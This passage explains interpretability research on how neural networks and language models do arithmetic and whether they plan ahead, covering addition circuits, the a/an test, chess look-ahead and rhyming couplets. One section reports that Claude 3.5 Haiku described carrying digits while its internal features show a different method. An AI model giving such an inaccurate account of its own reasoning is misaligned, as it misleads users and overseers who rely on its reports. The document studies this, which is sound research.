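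The network therefore contained both methods for thousands of passes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general method as hampered during this period by "noise" from the memorised one. Anyone judging the network by its test scores halfway through would have concluded that it could only memorise, although much of the general method was already in place.

### A different algorithm with its own mistakes

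Similar networks can learn different methods of addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. The networks represented numbers as points on a circle. Some added the angles of the two points, which the researchers call the Clock algorithm. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint of the straight line between the points.

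An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 to 8. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

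The two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores, where w sets how far apart the numbers are on the circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. When the researchers kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle needn't be on another. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

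The algorithm a network learned depended on details of its design. The Clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can perform, and a network with fixed attention weights learned the Pizza algorithm instead.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add from a far more varied collection of text. Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature responded to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded its activity. The graph contained two paths:

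- **Size.** A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5.

The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate of 92. Children learn to get the 9 in the tens place by carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15. The estimate makes carrying unnecessary, and it can be fairly rough because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart.

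The last digit comes from a memorised table of one-digit sums, which most people also know by heart. The table needs only 100 entries, or 55 if order doesn't matter, while a table of all the sums the researchers ran would need 10,000.

The same entry is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements that each lasted 38 or 39 minutes, the feature for 6 and 9 was active where the model predicted that a measurement starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the lookup table supplies the last digit.

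Memorised strings like "36 + 59 = 95" would not help with either text. The model also has to work out that it should add, and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this for future research. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. When it completed "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer "9" but also contributed to the multiplication.

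When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where people describe the school method. That method also gives 95, so checking the arithmetic would not have shown that the explanation was wrong.

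### Heuristics or trigonometry

Two groups have looked for a more general description of how open models do arithmetic. They studied mostly the same models but reached opposite conclusions.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that the language models they tested do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They used activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic, then examined single neurons in those parts. For example, one neuron that is active on 226 − 68 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the right answer, and together they usually make it the most probable token.

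To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy dropped by an average of 29%, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on others. Problems that the model got wrong had no fewer matching neurons than those it got right, but those neurons raised the right answer's score a little less. In earlier versions of one model, Pythia, the researchers found that the rules had built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

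In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue instead that models use a version of the Clock algorithm. They approximated the activations for a number a with a nine-term formula: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With T = 10, the cosine and sine go round a circle once every ten numbers, so 6, 16 and 36 share a position. Combining a circle with the steadily increasing term a makes a helix.

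They then replaced the model's real activation with the formula's output. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the end of the prompt, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers couldn't find where the network carries out the trigonometric identities, so they have better evidence for the helices than for the algorithm.

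| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J |
| Problems | Four operations on numbers that each fit in one token | Addition of numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Performance explained | 96%, using only the parts of the network they identified | About 75%, using formulas in place of the activity of important GPT-J neurons |
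| Neurons explained | 91% of the most important ones match a rule | The most important ones follow the periods of the helix |

The 96% and the 75% aren't comparable. The 96% is evidence that Nikankin and colleagues found the right parts of the network, but not that those parts work by heuristics. The 75% comes from a harder test, because the formulas had to replace the neurons' own activity. The 91% depends on rules that the researchers defined after looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60%.

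The two descriptions can also apply to the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activity is proportional to

cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10).

One neuron is most active when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic about last digits, while another group would call it part of a circle with a period of 10. The two groups disagree about whether the neurons implement a collection of unrelated rules, as Nikankin and colleagues claim, or are parts of one scheme.

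A network's method can look disorderly because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier studies suggested that networks used a much messier method for modular multiplication than for addition. By relabelling each number as a power of a fixed number, the paper found an orderly method in which the network multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

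### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reconciliation. It tests Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to make 14 and then converts 14 to February. Its activations arrange the months in a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps round that circle.

The researchers showed this by patching activations in both directions between addition problems and questions about months. When they inserted the activations for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the activations for six months after August into an addition problem, it tended to answer "14", or sometimes "114". It gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never answered with a month.

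Just 28 neurons in one layer do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. They fall into separate groups, each computing the sum for a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Any one of these neurons could easily be mistaken for a heuristic about even numbers or last digits, but together they represent the sum in an organised way. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found a similar division in a small network, where each neuron specialised in one frequency.

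*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls Llama's method a "truly general and reliable algorithm". The evidence for generality is good, because directions that the researchers found using ordinary sums also changed the model's answers about months. But they had to make these edits ten times as strong as the normal activations, which suggests that other parts of the network also contribute. The model isn't fully reliable, since it answered only 82% of the month questions correctly, even when they covered no more than 12 months. Most of its mistakes involved going past the end of the year. When it gave the wrong month, patching often showed that it had computed the right sum but failed to convert it to the right month.

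### What each part gets wrong

In Claude's method for 36 + 59, an exact last digit and an estimate less than five out are enough to fix the answer for any two numbers below 100. If the estimate is always that good, the whole procedure is an algorithm for two-digit addition, built from a lookup table and a heuristic. Its parts should produce different mistakes:

| Part | Contribution to 36 + 59 | Expected mistake |
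|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 | The wrong last digit wherever the model uses that entry |
| Heuristic | The sum is near 92 | An answer that is ten out, such as 85 |
| Algorithm | Choose the number that fits both | Failures on any kind of problem for which a step is unreliable |

The change from 1995 to 1998 is an example of the first kind of mistake, though the researchers caused it. Pizza's trouble with opposite numbers and Llama's trouble with the end of the year are examples of the last kind.

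Longer sums add another source of error. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to compute each carry before it writes the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. Together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, so the carry into the hundreds digit is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model makes a slightly noisy estimate of the unrounded value, here 1.51, and rounds it down. A small error at 1.51 doesn't change the carry, but at 0.98 it can push the estimate above 1 and make the digit one too high.

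The model's mistakes clustered where the true value was close to a whole number, as this explanation predicts. Nothing about a lookup table would make it fail there, and the school method works from right to left, so it never has to estimate a carry. How the noise arises is less certain, because much of the evidence comes from probes on the last layer.

Other models may change their method with the length of the numbers. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), one formula predicted how accurately DeepSeek and Gemini Flash added numbers of different lengths, but it failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt made Pro follow a set digit-by-digit procedure, its errors fitted the formula too. The paper suggests that Pro may otherwise choose different algorithms for different lengths. If so, a description of how a model adds two-digit numbers may not apply when it adds longer ones.

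## What counts as planning ahead

When Qwen3-4B adds long numbers from left to right, it has to account for digits it hasn't written yet, because they affect the carry. A model that plans a whole line around the word "rabbit" would also have to choose the earlier words to suit it. People call both "planning", so whether a language model plans depends a good deal on the definition.

### Reading a later token from present activations

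By the weakest definition, a model plans if its current activations contain information about tokens it will write later. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by using the activations at a single token to predict what the model would write two or more positions later. At some layers, these predictions matched the model's own more than 48% of the time.

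Unlike Pal and colleagues, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the word "planning", in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes could predict properties of the whole response, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps, the character in a story and the option chosen at the end of a multiple-choice answer.

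Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this definition is too weak. Suppose a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe at "4" could learn to predict that the model will print "10" three numbers later. But the model can produce the sequence by adding two each time, without representing "10" until it gets there.

Hanna and Ameisen also repeated one of Dong and colleagues' experiments, giving several models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama 3 8B and some of the Qwen-3 models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. They then added a step to the experiment, replacing the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If a model had stored its choice there, it should have switched to the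 other animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all.

The models could still have chosen an animal early and stored the choice at several positions, since the edit changed only one position. But the probe may have only picked up clues from the first sentence. The continuations show no sign of preparation either. One introduced "a small, curious fox", and the words before "fox" would suit many animals.

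### Forward and backward planning

Even an activation that affects a later token may not be part of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the representation probably doesn't help produce "is".

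They therefore set two conditions for planning, which the same representation has to meet:

1. Forward planning: it causes the model to produce a particular token or concept at least two tokens later.
2. Backward planning: it causes the model to write earlier tokens that prepare for that token or concept.

"Austin" meets only the forward condition.

*What's the plan?* uses the same two terms but defines forward planning more loosely. An early activation only has to encode some property of the later token, such as its rhyme. The paper adds a causal requirement in its definition of "successful" planning.

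In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use the logit lens to check whether a sparse feature promotes a token that the model generates later. They then subtract the feature and have the model generate the text again.

| | The later token | The tokens before it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes the model to write it | The same representation causes the model to write tokens that prepare for it |
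| *What's the plan?* ("successful" planning) | A representation helps cause the model to write it | They make the later token more likely |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature promotes it, and subtracting the feature removes it from the output | Subtracting the feature changes the next token and at least one other token |

The last definition is easier to test automatically, but it doesn't require the tokens in between to suit the later one. An edit that merely garbled the text would also change those tokens. Nainani and colleagues label such cases "can't say" instead of counting them as planning. They use the same label when the later token already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be attending to it there.

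One of their examples comes from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, writing a Python program that sorts pairs by their second element. The usual way to do this is

sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1]),

where x[1] is the second element, because Python counts from zero. When the model was about to write the comma after "marks", features that promote "1" were already active. When the researchers subtracted them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The "1" never appeared and the program failed its test. This is a good example of backward planning, because the comma is only needed if a sorting rule follows.

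For other tokens, the features mattered only just before Gemma wrote the token they promote. Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation. Gemma switched between planning and improvisation on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires a model to prepare only one word ahead. It reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to continue with "an accountant". English uses "an" before a vowel sound, so the right article depends on a noun the model has not yet written.

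They wrote 458 such descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without considering the noun at all. They therefore measured recall, which for "an" is the share of the 105 descriptions on which the model actually chose "an". The results for Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, were:

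| Parameters | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Above 80% | About zero, because the models always chose "a" |
| 4 and 8 billion | Above 80% | In between, and higher for the larger model |
| 14 billion | Above 80% | Above 80% |

The smaller models might have failed because they didn't know the noun, so Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article. Most models then produced the expected noun in more than 60% of cases, and the larger ones in more than 80%. The result was clearer in a parallel task, where a model continues a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. The small models could work out the number but didn't use it when choosing the verb, so they produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

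To find out how the larger models chose the article, Hanna and Ameisen drew attribution graphs. At the word "is", before the article, Qwen-3 14B had active features for "accountant". These activated other features that promote "an". The researchers then edited the features for the expected noun in two ways:

- On descriptions that a model got right, they set the features to zero. This made "an" less likely where it was correct.
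- On descriptions that a model got wrong, they raised the features to five times their usual strength. This made "an" much more likely where it was correct, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Neither edit had much effect where the right article was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the noun only needs to affect the choice when the default is wrong. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help, so the improvement did not come from disturbing the network in general. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer of these noun features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right, so they seem to have the mechanism, but it isn't reliably active.

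The feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" by accident, simply because the two words' directions overlap in the output scores. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the noun features while holding all the others fixed, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. The effect was much weaker, and the amplification lowered the right article's probability as often as it raised it. The noun features' influence therefore passes mostly through the features that promote the article.

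Another objection is that "an accountant" may be a single stored phrase. A model that retrieves the phrase would start with "an" because the phrase does, just as it would start a long word with its first piece. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be a stored phrase. This is a fair reply, although it doesn't rule out a stored phrase in the accountant case. The mechanism also varies between languages. In Spanish, where the article has to match the noun's gender, even the best model chose "la" in no more than about 60% of the cases that needed it, and editing the noun features had little effect.

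Whether this example counts as planning also depends on the definition. Nainani and colleagues require a change in the next token and in at least one other token before the planned one. No token comes between "an" and "accountant", so their definition, read literally, excludes the example. Hanna and Ameisen count it as simple planning, and they report that even Qwen-3 14B rarely plans several tokens ahead. Saying that a model plans is therefore a fairly weak claim when the evidence is its choice between "a" and "an".

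### Steering the article in 23 models

*What's the plan?* tested a similar choice in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The questions had answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". To make a steering vector, the researchers averaged a model's activations over 13 questions about one noun, subtracted the average for the other noun and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the result at one position near the end of a new question and looked at the model's answer.

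Steering the models towards a noun made them write both the noun and its article more often. Steering from "eye" towards "heart", for example, made them write "a" more often and "an" less often. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. The nouns were harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than a question about that other noun would have. Steering worked better on neutral questions, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which could be answered with either "elephant" or "whale".

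The paper concludes that planning occurs in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, but Qwen-3 models of about that size always chose "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's test. The results are compatible, because an edit can change how often a model writes "an" even if the model is bad at choosing it without the edit. The steering vector also comes from comparing questions that need "an" with questions that need "a", so part of it could promote the article directly rather than through the noun.

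A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B helps distinguish these explanations. The prompt was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the model continued an answer that began "Now there". Steering towards "1" made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead wrote "is" into the answer without steering, the model never continued with "1". The verb alone therefore could not explain the wrong number, so the steering vector must also have carried some information about the number.

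That question was an unusually favorable example. Across all questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. Steering in the opposite direction changed the verb in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. Steering can evidently change a verb without changing the number that was supposed to determine it, so the article results alone are only moderate evidence of backward planning.

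### Information that happens to be useful later

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways a model's current computation may help it predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it helps with a later token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something because it helps with the next token, and the result turns out to be useful again later. For instance, a model that has recognised a text as a recipe can use this to predict the next word and many later ones. This is an example of breadcrumbs because the model would have recognised the recipe even if the later words did not matter.

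The distinction depends on training. Attention lets later positions read earlier activations, so ordinary training adjusts the computation at each position for the benefit of later predictions as well as the present one. Wu, Morris and Levine compared this with "myopic" training, which adjusts the computation at each position only to improve the prediction made there. They call the difference in performance the myopia gap:

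myopia gap = loss after myopic training − loss after ordinary training.

The myopic model should do worse than the ordinary model if the ordinary model does extra computation for later tokens, but about as well if everything useful for later tokens is also useful for predicting the next one.

A transformer learned an artificial task that was impossible without pre-caching. On ordinary text, the gap was small for a model the size of GPT-2, so most of the useful information seems to have been breadcrumbs. The gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible in larger models.

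A model can do either pre-caching or backward planning without the other. The "accountant" features lower the loss on the very next token, "an", so even myopic training could produce them. An early "Austin" representation doesn't help to predict "is", so if the model forms it to help predict the later word, it is pre-caching without planning backward. GPT-2's small myopia gap therefore doesn't show whether it plans backward over short distances.

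### How far ahead the information reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead a model's activations carry information. They trained transformers with the same design as GPT-3 Small. Some learned sentences from an artificial grammar, while others learned to find a path between two numbered nodes in a network, given a list of its connections.

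The researchers compressed a model's activations on the prompt into one of a limited number of codes. They did the same for the activations from which it chose each later token, and counted which codes occurred together. From the counts they computed the mutual information,

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

which is zero if knowing one code tells you nothing about the other, and grows as the codes become better guides to each other.

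The answer depended on the task. For the grammar, where neighbouring tokens constrain each other most, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. For path-finding, it stayed high along the path. On short paths with two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt activations contained more information about the node next to the goal than about the one the model had to write first. This would be expected if the model worked backwards from the goal, though the researchers note that the later node may simply be less uncertain.

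They also built problems with two correct paths and a decoy, none of which shared any nodes. They asked whether a model that wrote one correct path also had information about the other. Some of the models trained on ordinary next-token prediction, while others had to predict several upcoming tokens at once during training:

| Path length | Training | Information about the unused path, relative to the decoy | Correct paths |
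|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

A ratio above 1 means the activations contained more information about the unused path than about the decoy. Such a result goes beyond predicting the output, because the model never wrote the unused path. But mutual information has the same limitation as a probe, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct measure of planning.

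### Look-ahead in a chess network

Causal evidence of longer look-ahead comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero is a neural network that takes a board position and assigns a probability to each possible move. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied it on puzzles with a single best sequence of moves, chosen because they are hard to solve without considering later moves.

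"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes experiments that replaced the network's internal activations for individual squares with activations from a different position, a method called activation patching. Patching the squares where pieces would land later in the winning sequence had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose now. Those squares should not matter especially if the network chose its move by simple rules about the present position. The result suggests that later moves influence the current one, as when a player gives up a rook because of a checkmate two moves later.

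Jenner and colleagues did not work out the exact algorithm or test whether Leela compares several sequences. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that Leela considers more than one sequence and sometimes uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions. Look-ahead doesn't guarantee a good move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets" and attributes the forgetting to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

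The Leela result shows that a network can learn to use later moves in choosing the present one without anyone programming it to do so. It does not show that language models look ahead, because Leela learned from chess rather than text. Chess may especially favour looking ahead, since the best move often depends on what happens several moves later, whereas many words are easy to predict from the few before them.

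### Why next-token training may discourage planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, designed a task that is easy for a person and hard for a model trained in the usual way. It uses a star-shaped graph with several arms that meet at the start. For example, a graph with three arms could be:

1 – 4 – 7 – 10

1 – 5 – 8 – 11

1 – 6 – 9 – 12

The prompt lists the connections in random order and gives the start, 1, and the goal, 11. The model has to write the path 1, 5, 8, 11. Only the choice of 5 is difficult. To get it right, the model has to follow each arm to its end or work backwards from 11 to 8 to 5. After 5, it can follow the one connection that leads onwards.

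During training, the model receives the real earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing, so it already has the 5 in its input when it has to predict the 8. It can therefore learn to predict every step after the first by looking up which node follows the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

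If the model uses the cheat and guesses the arm, it gives 5 a probability of 1/3 and the other two nodes a probability of 1. Its average loss is

(−ln ⅓ + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.37.

With ten nodes to predict instead of three, the average loss would be only 0.11, but the model would still choose the wrong arm two times out of three. A model can therefore have a low loss even when it completely fails to plan.

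The cheat also makes the first step harder to learn. Without it, the model would have to learn that 8 comes before 11 to predict 8, which would take it part of the way to finding 5. Once it can predict 8 by looking at 5, training no longer pushes it to learn this. The only remaining training signal comes from predicting the first node, which requires the whole chain of steps at once. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that this signal is too weak. Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed that their models had learned the cheat by checking that the models would follow an arm that did not lead to the goal.

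"Teacherless" training can remove the cheat by replacing the earlier answer tokens with copies of a single uninformative token, so the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt. Some models trained this way solved the task, which supports the explanation, although *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method did not work consistently. Writing the path in reverse also helps. From 11, the only connection leads to 8, and from 8 the only unused connection leads to 5, so no step requires looking ahead.

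These results show that next-token training can fail to produce planning, but not that it always fails. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' models usually found the shorter paths after ordinary next-token training, and predicting several tokens at once helped only on the longer ones.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason planning is rare in Qwen-3. If a model in training wrongly predicts "a", it still continues from the correct "an", so the mistake does no further harm. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own tokens, so a bad early choice can ruin the answer. The evidence on whether later training increases planning is mixed. Compared with the base models, the instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models were much better at choosing "is" before "1", but slightly worse at choosing "an". Hanna and Ameisen think the training data explains this, since instruction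 tuning includes a lot of mathematics, while the accountant sentences look more like ordinary text.

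## The evidence from rhyming couplets

Couplets are a good test of whether a model plans several words ahead. The first line determines what sound the second should end on, but the model is free to choose the words leading up to it. At the line break, the model has all the information it needs to pick a rhyme but has not started writing the second line.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises its rhymes. They first hypothesized that features for sound and features for meaning would combine at the end of the second line to promote "rabbit". But their attribution graph for the word showed that an important part of the computation took place at the line break. Features on "it", at the end of the first line, activated features for words with a similar ending. These in turn activated features at the line break for two candidate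 words, "rabbit" and "habit", and those features promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

The researchers then edited the real model. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the candidate words or the rhyme sound, and in some runs activated others. These edits strongly affected the probability of the last word. In one test, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green" found in another poem. They tried this edit at different tokens, one at a time, and it had an effect only at the line break.

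Part of this result is expected, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break, so there is little to suppress anywhere else. But activating the "green" feature changes the model's internal state at any token, and activating it elsewhere didn't make the model end the line with "green". The model seems to take its candidate for the last word specifically from the line break.

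The researchers drew a second graph, for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", to see whether the candidate also affects the words before it. The same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, such as "like a". A comparison makes it easier to end a line about a man's hunger with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison.

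"Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so if the model had stored only that sound at the line break, nothing there would have favoured one word over the other. The edit shows that the model represented particular words.

Lindsey and colleagues also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and report that the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This usually spoiled the rhyme, but the model often wrote a sensible line around the new word. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model had originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". The edits changed this as follows:

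| Activated word | Second line |
|---|---|
| green | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| rabbit | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. |

Other lines were more forced, such as "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so it isn't quite clear which lines count as successes in the 70% figure.

The 70% measures how well the model responds to a word that someone else has chosen, so it doesn't show how often the model chooses one early by itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated, which is a better guide to how often that happens. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that their set of features may have lacked one for the word it had planned. Because of the second possibility, the true share could be higher than half.

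People outside Anthropic can't repeat these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they have no access to its activations. Later studies have used open models.

### Models that find the rhyme late

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no features at any step of the line that met their criteria for planning.

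They then examined the features behind "habit" and found two groups. One responded to sounds such as "et", and the other to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the final step. Gemma therefore seems to have combined sound and theme late, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to do. The line also looks improvised, since "crunchy" suits a carrot much better than a habit, but this is only one couplet from a small model.

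*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the base version of the same model and Llama 3.2 1B on more examples. Gemma never rhymed when it was given only one line, so the prompts began with a complete couplet on a different rhyme. In one example, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words like "about" and activated one for "around", repeating this at each token in turn. The probability of "around" as the next word was about 5 in 100 million when the intervention was at any position except the last, where it was 46%.

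The first version of this paper, from April 2026, presented the jump as a replication of Anthropic's result. A note added in July withdraws part of that claim, because Anthropic's edit worked at the line break and Jacopin's worked at the last token before the rhyme. The note reports further experiments in which the same edit had no effect at the line break in either model. An edit that works only at the last token before the rhyme changes the next word, which requires no planning, so the result is better evidence that these two models choose the rhyme late than that they plan it.

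Jacopin's paper also reports a 70% figure, which is easy to confuse with the one for Claude. It is the share of Gemma tests (95 of 136) in which the activated word's probability peaked at the last token, whether or not the model would have written the word.

Larger models can also leave the rhyme until late in the line. Hanna and Ameisen drew attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets from each of their Qwen-3 models. In one couplet, the 14-billion-parameter model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". There was little sign of planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry became active and directed attention to the end of the first line. Attention then copied features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they eventually made "laid" more likely.

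Qwen therefore gets the rhyme sound well into the line, but before it writes the rhyming word. A study that distinguishes only between planning at the line break and improvising at the last word would have no category for this.

### Editing the word that sets the rhyme

A model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line still depends on the last word of the first line. Editing the activations at that word should therefore change the rhyme, even if the model hasn't planned ahead. This matters because some of the broadest claims about planning come from edits at that position.

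*What's the plan?* used ten families of rhyming words. The researchers made steering vectors from 85 first lines per family, using the same method as for "a" and "an", and added them at a single token of a new first line. For example, they could steer the continuation of a line ending in "brick" towards words that rhyme with "pain". They tested each family on 20 other first lines, with 50 continuations of each.

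This steering worked in all 23 models when applied at the last word of the first line. Steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one, except in two small base models that rhymed badly even without steering. The paper concludes that implicit planning is universal among these models.

Hanna and Ameisen made a similar edit in Qwen-3. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and located the features for rhyme sounds at the end of each line. They set the original sound's features to −3 times their normal activation and added features for a different sound at 7 times theirs. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. This success rate is moderate, but even the best model produced an exact rhyme only about 60% of the time without any edit. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

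Both results have a simpler explanation. Suppose a person writes most of the second line without thinking about rhyme, then checks the first line before choosing the last word. If someone has secretly changed "brick" to "pain", the person will choose a word that rhymes with "pain", even though they had no plan for the change to affect. Hanna and Ameisen's own graphs suggest that Qwen works similarly, because it attends to the end of the first line when it is already partway through the second.

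The same problem affects activation patching. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". They replaced the model's activation at "fright" with its activation at "fear", and the model completed the couplet with "someone would appear". In four of the five successful examples they print, they made the edit at layer 0, 1 or 2, where the activation contains little more than the word itself. Editing it there is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so any model that can rhyme should respond to it.

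When Ma and Rui inserted zeros or an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the new rhyme hardly ever appeared. So the original effect depended on the inserted word and wasn't just the result of disturbing the network, but these tests don't show when the model used the word.

### The line break in open models

The line break is a better place for the test because its token has no sound. If an edit there changes the rhyme, attention must already have brought information about the rhyme to that position, and later computation must use it.

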